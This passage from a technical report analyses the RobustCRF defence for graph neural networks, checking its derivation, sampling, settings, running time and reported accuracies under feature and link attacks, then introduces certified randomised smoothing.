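The first potential penalises a corrected output for differing from the classifier's original prediction. The second penalises linked inputs for having different corrected outputs, and the penalty grows with their similarity $g_{ab}$. The weight $\sigma$, a number between 0 and 1, balances the two. (It is not the non-linear function $\sigma$ in the GCN formula.) At $\sigma = 1$ the CRF leaves every prediction unchanged. At $\sigma = 0$ the original prediction for $a$ is ignored, and with one iteration and equal similarities the method reduces to a form of randomised smoothing.

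Both ideas predate RobustCRF. The survey *Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes a CRF layer that produces a random vector around the previous layer's output, with a constraint that keeps similar nodes close together. This appears to be the layer of Gao and colleagues. Abbahaddou and colleagues do not cite the paper by Gao and colleagues, so it is unclear whether they drew on it. RobustCRF is new in applying the CRF to whole inputs instead of nodes, and at prediction instead of during training.

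### The update rule

Maximising the probability is the same as minimising the total penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to one corrected output $\tilde Y_a$ to zero gives

$$\sigma(\tilde Y_a-Y_a)+(1-\sigma)\sum_b g_{ab}(\tilde Y_a-\tilde Y_b)=0$$

and solving this for $\tilde Y_a$ gives a weighted average of the original output and the neighbours' corrected outputs. Those neighbours depend on their own neighbours in turn, so the method starts from the classifier's outputs and repeats the averaging:

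$$\tilde Y_a^{\,k+1}=\frac{\sigma Y_a+(1-\sigma)\sum_b g_{ab}\,\tilde Y_b^{\,k}}{\sigma+(1-\sigma)\sum_b g_{ab}},\qquad \tilde Y^{\,0}=Y$$

If the outputs are class probabilities and the similarities are not negative, each iteration also produces class probabilities, because the weights are positive and add up to one.

Abbahaddou and colleagues reach the same rule by a longer route. They regard the original problem as intractable, partly because $Z$ is hard to compute and partly because the CRF may have infinitely many links. They therefore use a mean-field approximation, which replaces $P$ by a simpler distribution $Q$ in which all the corrected outputs are independent:

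$$Q(\tilde Y)=\prod_a Q_a(\tilde Y_a)$$

Among all distributions of this form, they look for the one closest to $P$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A standard result gives each factor as $Q_a \propto \exp\{\mathbb{E}_{-a}[\log P]\}$, where the average runs over all the outputs except $\tilde Y_a$. With the two potentials, this becomes

$$Q_a(\tilde Y_a)\propto\exp\Big\{-\sigma\|\tilde Y_a-Y_a\|_2^2-(1-\sigma)\sum_b g_{ab}\|\tilde Y_a-\mu_b\|_2^2\Big\}$$

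where $\mu_b$ is the mean of $Q_b$. This is a normal distribution, and its peak is the weighted average in the update rule.

Equation 7 in the paper, which corresponds to this formula, appears to lack the minus sign, and the thesis repeats the omission. Without the minus sign, the expression grows without limit as $\tilde Y_a$ moves away from the original output, so it could not be a probability distribution. The next equation in the paper is correct, so the error does not affect the method.

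### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes. An attack has lowered the probability of a node's true class to 0.40, so the classifier gets the node wrong. The defender runs the classifier on five altered copies of the attacked graph, and they give the true class a probability of 0.62 on average. Each copy has a similarity of 1. After one iteration with $\sigma = 0.9$, the corrected probability is

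$$\frac{0.9\times0.40+0.1\times5\times0.62}{0.9+0.1\times5}=\frac{0.67}{1.4}\approx0.479$$

The prediction improves but is still wrong. With $\sigma = 0.5$ it becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.40+0.5\times5\times0.62}{0.5+0.5\times5}=\frac{1.75}{3}\approx0.583$$

and the node is back in the right class. The changeover comes at $\sigma \approx 0.857$.

The correction also depends on the number of copies, because the rule adds up their weights without dividing by their number. Adding copies makes the average more precise, but it also shifts weight away from the original prediction, so $\sigma$ alone doesn't determine how much that prediction counts. At $\sigma = 0.9$, eight copies with the same average would give 0.504, just enough to correct the node, and twenty would give 0.552. If the defender could use all $10^{516}$ neighbours on Cora, the original prediction would count for practically nothing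 at any reasonable $\sigma$ below 1.

The example assumes that the model classifies the copies more accurately than the attacked graph, which is far from guaranteed. The defender doesn't have the clean graph, so the copies surround the attacked one. If the boundary between two classes is straight and the attacked input is just on the wrong side, then for every copy that random feature noise moves towards the boundary, an equally likely copy moves the same distance away from it. The average therefore stays on the wrong side, whatever $\sigma$ is. The correction works only if the boundary curves so that the attacked input is in a small misclassified region surrounded by mostly correct predictions.

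### What the iterations converge to

The repeated averaging solves a system of linear equations. Let $G$ be the matrix of similarities for a finite CRF, with zeros where two inputs have no link, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The most probable outputs then satisfy

$$\big(\sigma I+(1-\sigma)(D-G)\big)\,\tilde Y=\sigma Y$$

The paper's proof also assumes a finite CRF, which Abbahaddou and colleagues consider realistic if its nodes are the inputs the model actually receives.

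The mean-field means are exact here, although mean-field methods usually return approximate answers. All the penalties are quadratic, so $P$ is a joint normal distribution over the corrected outputs, and its most probable point is also its mean. The mean-field means satisfy the same linear equations as that point. The approximation gets only the spread wrong, because it ignores how the outputs vary together, and RobustCRF never uses the spread. Pixel labelling is harder because the labels are separate categories and no such equations exist. *Conditional Random Fields as Recurrent Neural Networks* describes exact minimisation as intractable for that task, and its mean-field step gives only an approximate answer.

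The partition function $Z$ is not an obstacle either, because it is the same for every candidate $\tilde Y$ and so does not affect which one is most probable. The only real difficulty is the size of the CRF.

For any $\sigma$ above zero, the system has one solution, and the iterations converge to it from any starting point because the diagonal entry in each row of the matrix exceeds the others combined by exactly $\sigma$. Abbahaddou and colleagues claim only that their objective reaches a local optimum, which is weaker than what their formulas imply.

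Stopping before the probabilities converge can still change the predicted class. For example, a CRF might have only two inputs, with original true-class probabilities of 0.40 and 0.62, a similarity of 1 and $\sigma = 0.5$. After one iteration, the first input's probability is 0.51 and its predicted class is correct. After two, the probability is 0.455 and the prediction is wrong again, and the probability eventually settles at 0.473. The first iteration overshoots because it pulls the first input towards a neighbour that has not yet moved. RobustCRF always stops after two iterations, so the number of iterations is part of the method's definition.

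### Drawing altered graphs

RobustCRF deals with the size of the CRF by drawing $L$ random neighbours of an input and averaging over those. For altered links it measures distance by counting the differing entries of the two adjacency matrices, without renumbering the nodes. It draws each copy in two steps and then gives it a weight:

1. Choose the number of flips $d$ between 0 and $r$, with probability $\binom{r}{d}/2^r$.
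2. Pick $d$ positions of the adjacency matrix at random and flip each one.
3. Give the copy the similarity $g_{ab}=\binom{r}{d}/2^r$.

Step 1 draws the number of flips from a binomial distribution centred on $r/2$, the same distribution as the number of heads in $r$ tosses of a fair coin. The sampling is therefore not uniform over the graphs within the radius, although Abbahaddou and colleagues describe it that way. Cora has 5,208 links by the paper's count, and the radius is 2% of that, or 104 flips. A typical copy therefore has about 52 flips, and about 95% of copies have between 42 and 62.

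A uniform sample would look very different. An undirected graph with $n$ nodes has $n(n+1)/2$ entries to flip, including the diagonal, which is about 3.67 million for Cora. The number of graphs exactly $d$ flips away is

$$\binom{n(n+1)/2}{d}$$

Graphs 104 flips away outnumber those 103 flips away by about 35,000 to one, so almost every uniform draw would use all 104 flips. The sampler seems to use $r$ where it should use $n(n+1)/2$. Abbahaddou and colleagues use the correct formula in the appendix, where they count a graph's neighbours. The mistake may not be harmful, because it perturbs the copies less than intended, but a stated radius of 2% of the links in practice changes about 1% of them in each copy.

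Step 3 is harder to justify. Similarity should fall as two graphs grow further apart, but this formula peaks at half the radius. On Cora, a copy with 52 flips has a similarity of about 0.078, while a copy with no flips, identical to the input, has about $5\times10^{-32}$. The same formula also governs how often each number of flips occurs, so copies at middle distances both occur more often and receive higher similarity.

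The positions of the flips matter even more than their number. Only about one in 700 pairs of Cora papers has a link, so a random flip almost always adds one. With 52 flips, only about one copy in fourteen removes a link, and the chance that a copy removes a particular false link, or restores a particular link that the attacker deleted, is about 1 in 70,000. Nearly every copy therefore keeps all of the attacker's changes and adds about 52 random links. If the seven classes were equally large, six out of seven of these links would join papers of different classes, which is the kind of link that DICE adds.

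The added links have little effect on most nodes. For a Cora paper with four links, the paper or one of its neighbours gains a new link in about 18% of the copies. In the rest, a two-layer GCN receives almost the same input as in the attacked graph and gives almost the same output. Averaging can therefore help only nodes whose wrong predictions are fragile enough for a few random links to undo. When an attack alters links, this situation is very different from an isolated error among correct neighbours.

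The sampler for features comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers, and Abbahaddou's thesis explains it. It measures how far a copy is from the original by the node whose features have moved the most, draws this distance first and the direction afterwards. For $K$ features per node, the distance $s$ has the density

$$p(s)=\frac{K}{r}\Big(\frac{s}{r}\Big)^{K-1},\qquad 0\le s\le r$$

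With Cora's 1,433 features, more than half of the uniform draws lie in the outermost 0.05% of the radius, because almost all the volume of such a high-dimensional space is near the surface. The similarity is the cosine between the original and altered feature matrices, which increases as the matrices become more alike.

### The published settings

Abbahaddou and colleagues used two iterations and five copies throughout, and chose the radius and $\sigma$ separately for each graph and each kind of attack. The last column of the table shows the share of the weight in one update that goes to the copies rather than the original prediction. These percentages follow from the update rule with $L = 5$. For features they are upper limits, since a cosine cannot exceed 1, and for links they assume the average similarity that the sampler produces.

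| Copies alter | Graph | Radius $r$ | $\sigma$ | Weight on the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| features | Cora | 0.1 | 0.9 | up to 36% |
| features | CiteSeer | 0.9 | 0.8 | up to 56% |
| features | PubMed | 0.3 | 0.9 | up to 36% |
| features | CS | 0.3 | 0.5 | up to 83% |
| links | Cora | 104 flips | 0.05 | 84% |
| links | CoraML | 164 flips | 0.2 | 47% |
| links | CiteSeer | 182 flips | 0.05 | 80% |
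| links | PolBlogs | 95 flips | 0.05 | 85% |

(The radii for links use the link counts from the paper's list of datasets. The tests themselves ran on each graph's largest connected part, which can have fewer links, so the true radii may be smaller and the weights slightly higher.)

The values of $\sigma$ make the two versions look more different than they are. On Cora, $\sigma$ is 0.05 for links, but the average similarity for links is only about 0.055, so the original prediction keeps 16% of the weight. With a similarity of 1, it would keep about 1%. The 16% is close to the result of the second calculation in the worked example, where $\sigma$ was 0.5. The average similarity also falls as the radius grows, roughly as $1/\sqrt{\pi r}$, so enlarging the radius weakens the correction unless $\sigma$ is lowered too.

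For features on Cora, the copies stay very close to the attacked input. The random attack, with a noise scale of 0.5, moves a paper's features by a Euclidean distance of about $0.5\sqrt{1433}\approx19$. If RobustCRF measures distance the same way, as the thesis does when it estimates robustness, its copies lie within 0.1 of the attacked input. The clean input is then almost 200 times further away than any first-round copy. The method can smooth out irregularities in the classifier near the attacked input, but it can't reach the clean one.

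Abbahaddou and colleagues describe RobustCRF as independent of the attack, which is true in the sense that it needs no examples of attacks and computes no gradients. But the experiments tested the feature version against attacks on features and the link version against attacks on links, each with its own settings. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to choose one version or build a CRF that covers both, and the paper has no results for either case. The researchers also call their settings optimal without describing how they selected them, and they list none for Texas or OGB-arXiv. If they picked the settings by accuracy on the attacked test nodes, the reported gains would be too high. A defender in practice could not tune the method this way, because they would have no labels for those nodes.

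### Two iterations and the running time

A small, fixed CRF could store the output for every input and update them all together. RobustCRF has no such list, so it starts from the graph it has to classify and works outwards. With $L = 5$ copies per graph and $K = 2$ iterations, correcting the received graph twice requires five copies that have each been corrected once, and correcting each of those requires five copies of its own. The method therefore runs the classifier on the received graph, its 5 copies, and 25 copies of those copies.

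The second iteration spreads the weight further than one would expect from the radius. With Cora's settings for links, the received graph has 16% of the weight, the 5 copies have about 13%, and the 25 copies of copies have 71%. Copies of copies go through two rounds of random flips, so they typically differ from the received graph by about 104 links. This roughly makes up for the sampler using only half the radius, but it also means that most of the final prediction comes from the graphs with the largest number of random links.

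Abbahaddou reports in the thesis that a few iterations are often enough for convergence. For a fixed CRF in which every input gives its neighbours the same total weight, each iteration multiplies the largest remaining error by at most that weight. Two iterations with Cora's feature settings would leave at most 13% of the initial error, while two with its link settings could leave up to 71%. Actual convergence may be faster than these limits, but the paper has no table of accuracy against the number of iterations to show whether it is.

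Abbahaddou and colleagues put the cost at $L^K$ runs of the classifier, which counts only the last layer of copies. Including the received graph and the earlier copies, the total is

$$1+L+L^2+\dots+L^K$$

or 31 runs for the published settings. They measured the following average times, in seconds, on a machine with an RTX A6000 graphics card:

| Copies $L$ | No iterations | One iteration | Two iterations |
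|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 1.99 | 16.40 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 3.24 | 58.28 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 5.86 | 224.86 |

The column with no iterations gives the time for a plain prediction, which does not depend on $L$, so the differences there are noise. At the published settings, RobustCRF takes 63 times as long as a plain prediction. With twenty copies and two iterations, it takes nearly four minutes, or about a thousand times as long.

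The two-iteration times are nearly proportional to the full count of runs. Dividing them by 31, 111 and 421 gives between 0.52 and 0.54 seconds per run. The time grows exponentially with the number of iterations, $K$, but not with the number of copies, $L$, although Abbahaddou and colleagues write that it does with both. With two iterations, doubling the copies from ten to twenty makes the method about four times slower, which is quadratic growth. A third iteration with five copies would need 156 runs, or about 80 seconds at the same rate.

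These times apply to a whole graph, since each run of the classifier labels every node at once. A 16-second wait would be easy to accept for a library that classifies its papers once a month, but much harder for a service that has to respond each time someone adds a link, because any change to the graph means drawing new copies and running the classifier on all of them again. The runs are independent, so a defender with enough memory could do them in parallel. The same 31 runs would also allow a single iteration with 30 copies, all within the chosen radius, with a higher $\sigma$ to keep the balance between the copies and the original prediction.

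## How much accuracy does the conditional random field recover?

Abbahaddou and colleagues compared RobustCRF with an undefended GCN in 16 tests, each pairing one graph with one kind of attack. RobustCRF changed accuracy by less than two percentage points in 13 of them. The exceptions were two tests on Texas, where the undefended model's results varied too much for the gain to be meaningful, and one on PolBlogs.

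### The set-up

Every GCN in the main experiments has two layers and 16 hidden units and trains for 300 rounds. Each experiment is repeated ten times with new random starting weights. The attacks use random noise and PGD on the features, and DICE on the links.

The tests on features and on links use different splits of the data. The feature tests use the public splits, which have 140 labelled nodes on Cora. The link tests use only the largest connected part of each graph, with 10% of its nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. This gives the model nearly twice as many labels on Cora, which probably explains why the undefended GCN has a clean accuracy of 83.42% on the link split, compared with 80.66% on the public split.

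The paper names the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that succeed) as its measure but reports only accuracies, which show just the net effect of smoothing. If smoothing corrects thirty predictions and spoils twenty-five, the accuracy reflects only the net gain of five.

### Altered features

The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs.

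| Graph | Clean, GCN | Clean, RobustCRF | Noise, GCN | Noise, RobustCRF | PGD, GCN | PGD, RobustCRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.66 ± 0.41 | 80.63 ± 0.38 | 77.88 ± 0.90 | 78.28 ± 0.68 | 76.38 ± 0.72 | 76.41 ± 0.70 |
| CiteSeer | 70.37 ± 0.53 | 70.30 ± 0.43 | 66.65 ± 1.00 | 68.23 ± 0.57 | 67.57 ± 0.77 | 67.90 ± 0.63 |
| PubMed | 78.16 ± 0.67 | 78.20 ± 0.24 | 73.60 ± 0.75 | 74.37 ± 0.47 | 74.86 ± 0.65 | 75.17 ± 0.91 |
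| CS | 89.15 ± 2.06 | 88.16 ± 3.41 | 88.92 ± 2.04 | 88.30 ± 3.25 | 86.90 ± 1.91 | 85.60 ± 2.75 |
| Texas | 51.35 ± 18.53 | 61.08 ± 5.01 | 46.49 ± 15.75 | 57.30 ± 4.32 | 52.97 ± 19.19 | 62.16 ± 4.83 |
| OGB-arXiv | 60.41 ± 0.15 | 60.28 ± 0.15 | 58.97 ± 0.24 | 59.03 ± 0.26 | 50.24 ± 0.42 | 50.10 ± 0.56 |

Under PGD on Cora, the conditional random field raises accuracy by 0.03 points. The public split has 1,000 test nodes, so this is three more correct predictions out of 10,000 over the ten runs. Accuracy rises by 0.33 points on CiteSeer and 0.31 on PubMed, but falls by 1.30 on CS.

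To tell whether such a difference exceeds ordinary variation, one can divide it by its standard error. For two averages of ten runs with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{10}}$$

The standard error for CiteSeer under PGD is 0.31 points, so the gain of 0.33 is about one standard error. Chance alone produces a difference at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time. It produces a difference of two standard errors or more about once in twenty comparisons, and no gain under PGD is that large.

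The results under random noise are better. Accuracy rises by 1.58 points on CiteSeer (4.3 standard errors) and 0.77 points on PubMed (2.8 standard errors). The gain of 0.40 points on Cora is only 1.1 standard errors, and accuracy on CS falls again. With 16 tests, about one would be expected to pass two standard errors by chance, so the PubMed result is suggestive and the CiteSeer result is fairly solid.

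This calculation treats the two sets of runs as independent. A more sensitive test would take ten trained GCNs, run each with and without RobustCRF on the same attacked graphs, and record the change for each model. A gain of 0.3 points could then be convincing if it appeared in all ten. The paper gives only averages and deviations, so a reader can't make this model-by-model comparison.

The published settings do not easily explain the CiteSeer gain. As on Cora, the first-round copies stay very close to the attacked input. On CiteSeer, their distance from it is at most about 3% of the clean input's distance. Changes that small should alter the class only of nodes almost exactly on a boundary, yet the net gain is about 16 of 1,000 test nodes per run. Perhaps the code measures the radius differently, or perhaps the RobustCRF and baseline figures come from different GCNs.

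That second possibility has more support on Texas. RobustCRF is 9.19 points ahead there under PGD and 10.81 ahead under noise, but it is also 9.73 ahead on the clean graph, where there is no lost accuracy to recover. PGD raised the undefended GCN's accuracy on Texas from 51.35% to 52.97%.

All six Texas averages in the table are consistent with ten runs on 37 test nodes, so one node equals 2.7 points and the lead under PGD is 3.4 nodes per run. The GCN's standard deviation of 18.53 points on the clean graph suggests that a few runs failed badly. For example, eight runs at about 60% and two at about 16% would give almost exactly its clean average and deviation. RobustCRF's 61.08%, with a deviation of 5.01, looks like ten runs without such failures. Smoothing is unlikely to correct a failed model, because a model that misclassifies most nodes on one graph will also misclassify most of them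 on slightly altered copies. Most likely, the two rows come from different trained models, and the GCN row includes the failed ones.

The only large loss from a feature attack is on OGB-arXiv, where PGD lowers the undefended GCN's accuracy from 60.41% to 50.24%, more than twice the drop it causes on any other graph. RobustCRF scores 50.10% under the same attack, slightly below the undefended model, so it recovers none of the lost accuracy.

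### Altered links

RobustCRF does better against DICE, though not on every graph.

| Graph | Clean, GCN | Clean, RobustCRF | DICE, GCN | DICE, RobustCRF | Gain under DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.42 ± 1.00 | 83.52 ± 0.04 | 81.87 ± 0.73 | 82.44 ± 0.41 | 0.57 |
| CoraML | 85.60 ± 0.40 | 85.69 ± 0.09 | 83.34 ± 0.60 | 84.71 ± 0.32 | 1.37 |
| CiteSeer | 70.66 ± 1.18 | 72.16 ± 0.30 | 71.76 ± 1.06 | 71.48 ± 0.15 | −0.28 |
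| PolBlogs | 95.16 ± 0.64 | 95.40 ± 0.24 | 87.14 ± 0.86 | 90.46 ± 0.25 | 3.32 |

On PolBlogs, the gain is nearly 12 standard errors and equals about 41% of the accuracy the undefended GCN lost to the attack. On CoraML, it is 6.4 standard errors and about 61% of a much smaller loss. On Cora, the gain is borderline at 2.2 standard errors.

On CiteSeer, the undefended GCN is unexpectedly 1.10 points more accurate under DICE than on the clean graph. The rise is 2.2 standard errors, so it could be chance, but either way the attack did no measurable damage. RobustCRF is 1.50 points more accurate than the GCN on the clean graph and 0.28 points less accurate on the attacked one, the reverse of what one would want from a defence.

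The standard deviations in RobustCRF's clean results are also suspiciously small. On Cora, the test set has at most 2,166 nodes (80% of 2,708), so one node changes accuracy by at least 0.046 percentage points. A deviation of 0.04 means the ten runs classified almost exactly the same number of nodes correctly. Ten undefended GCNs differ by about twenty nodes, and lightly smoothing their outputs shouldn't remove those differences.

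Abbahaddou and colleagues don't explain this. One guess is that the RobustCRF row comes from a single trained GCN and ten random draws of altered copies, in which case its deviations reflect only the luck of the draw. The comparison would then be between one model and the average of ten. The right yardstick would be how far individual GCNs typically fall from that average, which is the standard deviation in the GCN column:

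- PolBlogs under DICE: the gain is 3.9 deviations, still well outside ordinary variation.
- CoraML under DICE: 2.3 deviations, which is suggestive.
- CiteSeer on the clean graph: 1.3 deviations, so picking a slightly better GCN would be enough to explain it.
- Cora under DICE: 0.8 deviations, which is nothing unusual.

PolBlogs is therefore the best evidence that the method works, although it isn't obvious why it works there. DICE could change about 1,900 links in that graph, while a typical first-round copy flips only about 47, chosen at random rather than to improve the prediction. The attack may have left many blogs only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where a small change in the average is enough to correct them. Counting the predictions that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong would help to test this explanation.

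### How much damage there was to repair

A defence can recover only the accuracy that an attack removed, so the next table shows how many points of accuracy the undefended GCN lost under each attack.

| Graph | Noise | PGD | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.78 | 4.28 | 1.55 |
| CoraML | not tested | not tested | 2.26 |
| CiteSeer | 3.72 | 2.80 | −1.10 |
| PubMed | 4.56 | 3.30 | not tested |
| CS | 0.23 | 2.25 | not tested |
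| Texas | 4.86 | −1.62 | not tested |
| PolBlogs | not tested | not tested | 8.02 |
| OGB-arXiv | 1.44 | 10.17 | not tested |

On CiteSeer and PubMed, random noise did more damage than the white-box PGD attack. The two budgets are in different units, so this is not a contradiction. But an optimised attack that does less harm than blind noise is not a demanding test, and Abbahaddou and colleagues discuss all these results under the heading "Worst-Case Adversarial Evaluation". (An attacker who also knows about the CRF would be a further step up.)

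Abbahaddou's thesis contains evidence that nominally the same attacks can do far more harm. Its fifth chapter tests the training-stage defence GCORN, and its sixth presents RobustCRF. Both chapters use the same noise scale, PGD rate and DICE budget, and both include an undefended GCN. Its accuracy under attack differs a great deal between them:

| Attack | Graph | GCN in the GCORN chapter | GCN in the RobustCRF chapter |
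|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Cora | 68.4% | 77.88% |
| Noise | CiteSeer | 57.8% | 66.65% |
| PGD | Cora | 54.1% | 76.38% |
| PGD | CiteSeer | 52.3% | 67.57% |
| PGD | CS | 71.3% | 86.90% |
| DICE | Cora | 74.9% | 81.87% |

The set-ups differ. In the GCORN chapter, Abbahaddou normalised the features before attacking them and added a small extra network after the two GCN layers. Normalising changes how large a given amount of noise is relative to the features, which may explain much of the gap for noise and PGD. It is less likely to explain the gap for DICE, which doesn't change the features, though a different split could account for some of that gap. Abbahaddou doesn't comment on the discrepancy.

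The 22-point difference in PGD's effect on Cora accuracy is far larger than any effect of RobustCRF in these tests. Nobody has reported how RobustCRF performs under the harsher version of the attack. It might recover more accuracy there because there is more to recover, but the OGB-arXiv result is not encouraging.

OGB-arXiv shows the opposite pattern. In the GCORN chapter, an undefended GCN has an accuracy of 67.5% under PGD, higher than the *clean* accuracy of 60.41% in the RobustCRF chapter. The GCORN chapter's model has 512 hidden units, while the RobustCRF chapter's apparently has 16, which is very few for a task with 40 classes. The two chapters may also use different versions of the graph. Even so, training a wider model on OGB-arXiv would probably help more than smoothing the outputs of a narrow one.

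### The effect of tuning

Abbahaddou and colleagues do not say how they chose the settings for each graph, so selection may have inflated the gains. But they used the same settings for both feature attacks, noise and PGD, so they do not seem to have tuned for each separately.

To estimate the possible bias, suppose the researchers try ten equally good settings, average the accuracy of each over ten runs, and keep the setting with the highest average. On CiteSeer or PubMed under PGD, each average has a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3 points. If the averages vary independently, the highest will be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average, or 0.3 to 0.4 points. That is as large as the reported gains of 0.33 and 0.31 points on those two graphs. The bias would be smaller if all ten settings used the same trained models, because their results would be correlated.

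Selection of this kind can't plausibly explain the 3.32-point gain on PolBlogs, and it probably isn't the main reason for the 1.58-point gain on CiteSeer under noise, but it makes the smaller gains very hard to interpret. The usual remedy is to choose settings on attacked validation nodes and use the test nodes only once. Every split in the paper includes validation nodes, so the researchers may well have done this.

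### The claimed trade-off

Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude that RobustCRF offers "the best trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy" and describe its improvement against attacks as substantial. Whether the trade-off is the best depends partly on how the trained defences perform in the same tests. Compared with the undefended GCN alone, RobustCRF preserves clean accuracy well. Its clean accuracy stays within 0.1 points of the GCN's on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed in the feature tests, and is no lower than the GCN's on any graph in the link tests.

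However, keeping clean accuracy is a small achievement for a method that hardly changes the predictions. On Cora under PGD, RobustCRF gains 0.03 points on the attacked graph and loses 0.03 on the clean one. On CS, its average is lower than the GCN's in all three conditions, though by less than the variation between runs. On OGB-arXiv, it is lower both on the clean graph and under PGD. The gains can fairly be called "substantial" on PolBlogs, and arguably on CoraML and on CiteSeer under noise, but not in any of the credible results under PGD.

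### Publication and replication

Abbahaddou and colleagues posted the RobustCRF paper as a preprint on 8 November 2024. Abbahaddou defended the thesis in July 2025, and it appeared online in February 2026. Its RobustCRF chapter and the matching appendix reproduce the preprint's accuracies and running times unchanged and add no new graphs or attacks. Abbahaddou words some claims slightly more cautiously in the thesis, changing the "optimal balance" between robustness and clean accuracy to a "good balance", but still calls the method the best trade-off in the conclusion.

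The preprint multiplies standard normal noise by 0.5, while the thesis gives 0.5 as the variance, which would correspond to a multiplier of about 0.71. The accuracies are identical, so this is presumably a notation error and not a new experiment.

The thesis's publication list includes the RobustCRF paper twice, under different titles and both times as a preprint, but gives conference versions for GCORN (ICLR 2024) and NoisyGNN (AAAI 2024). A limited search found no peer-reviewed version of the paper, no independent replication and no later work that uses the method as a baseline. Such work may exist, since the search did not cover everything that cites the paper.

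The most useful check would be to run RobustCRF on the same ten Cora models, once on the clean graph and once under each feature attack, using the code that Abbahaddou and colleagues have released. At the published average of 16.4 seconds per correction, this would take about eight minutes, plus the time to train the models and compute the attacks.

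## Which other methods stabilise predictions, and what can they guarantee?

RobustCRF averages a classifier's outputs over altered copies of the graph. The evidence that this helps is its accuracy under a few particular attacks. Randomised smoothing also uses altered copies, but it comes with a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann describe their version as the first for GNNs in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020).

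### A majority vote with a bound

Let $x$ be the graph written as one long list of zeros and ones, and let $\phi(x)$ be a randomly altered copy. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that the original classifier $f$ chooses most often on such copies:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_y\;\Pr\big(f(\phi(x))=y\big)$$

The certificate works because any given random copy can come from either the clean graph or the attacked graph, though with different probabilities, and the attacker can't control the random draws. The defender can take a class's share of the vote on one graph and calculate how low it could fall on the other, in the worst case over all classifiers with the same share on the first. This doesn't require analysing the network. If the lowest possible share is still above one half, the prediction cannot change.

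For example, suppose each entry of the adjacency matrix flips with probability 0.2 and the attacker adds one link. Copies of the clean graph lack that link 80% of the time, while copies of the attacked graph lack it only 20% of the time. A class wins 90% of the votes on the clean graph. In the worst case, it wins every copy without the link, because those copies become four times rarer after the attack. They supplied 0.8 of its share and now supply 0.2. The remaining 0.1 comes from copies with the link, which become four times more common. The class therefore keeps at least

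$$0.2+0.1\times4=0.60$$

of the votes, and the prediction has a certificate. A class that wins 85% might keep only $0.2+0.05\times4=0.40$, so it has none. The threshold is 87.5%. A class below it may well survive a real attack, since the actual network is unlikely to be the worst possible one, but the defender has no proof.

The defender sees only a finite number of votes, so Bojchevski and colleagues use a cautious lower limit on the vote share, which holds with 99% confidence. If all $n$ votes agree, that limit is $0.01^{1/n}$. This gives the following requirements at a flip probability of 0.2:

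| Altered entries | Vote share needed | Samples needed if all votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 35 |
| 2 | 96.9% | 146 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 588 |

A class that wins 90% of the votes, and not all of them, needs nearly a thousand samples to pass the first threshold.

With $r$ altered entries, the copies fall into $r+1$ groups, according to how many of those entries flipped. The rest of the graph is the same in both versions and cancels out, so the size of the graph doesn't affect the calculation. Bojchevski and colleagues call this their main technical advance, because the number of groups in an earlier certificate grew with the square of the input size.

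A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can still be wrong. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose prediction is both correct and certified at a given perturbation budget.

### Deleting often and adding rarely

A flip probability of 0.2 keeps the arithmetic simple but is too high for a real graph. On a version of Cora-ML with 2,810 papers, where the average paper has six links, it would give each paper about 560 false ones. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that even a probability of 0.01 adds about 28 per paper.

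They therefore delete existing links with one probability, $p_-$, and add missing ones with another, $p_+$. In one experiment on Cora-ML, $p_-$ is 0.4 and $p_+$ is 0.00002, so a typical copy loses about 3,400 of the graph's 8,416 links and gains about 90. Each false link the attacker added is missing from about 40% of the copies, whereas RobustCRF's random flips almost never remove one.

The two probabilities lead to very different guarantees for added and deleted links. For example, the noise might only delete links, with $p_-=0.8$. If the attacker adds one false link, 80% of the copies lose it, and those copies are like copies of the clean graph. A class with a vote share of $p$ on the clean graph therefore keeps at least $0.8p$. Two false links leave $0.64p$ and three leave $0.512p$. Four leave about $0.41p$, which is too little to certify even a unanimous vote.

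If the attacker instead removes $r$ links, the random copies would often have lost them anyway. The class then needs a vote share above

$$1-\tfrac12\,(0.8)^r$$

which is 60% for one removed link and 94.6% for ten.

This asymmetry helps a defender whose graph may already contain false links. If the attacker only added links, the clean graph is the received graph with some links removed, so a certificate against removals around the received graph also covers the clean one. If the attacker added ten links and a class wins 95% of the votes on the received graph, that class would have won on the clean graph too. Bojchevski and colleagues make the same point and add that in many applications attackers can add links more easily than they can remove them.

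The same reasoning applies to features that record which words a paper contains. The next table shows the largest number of changes that Bojchevski and colleagues could certify for a GCN, averaged over nodes.

| $p_-$ | $p_+$ | Deleted words | Added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Using separate probabilities raises the deletion budget from two words to as many as 18. The average of 2.14 additions in the last row is consistent with the limit of three derived above.

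### What the guarantee costs

These budgets cover changes anywhere in the graph, not only around the node in question, and they are small compared with the roughly 53 links that the PRBCD attacks on Cora in earlier sections could change. Links are also harder to certify than features, and added links are the hardest. Bojchevski and colleagues tested three kinds of GNN and concluded that none was really robust.

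Features with continuous values need a different formula. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, gives the radius for normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ as

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

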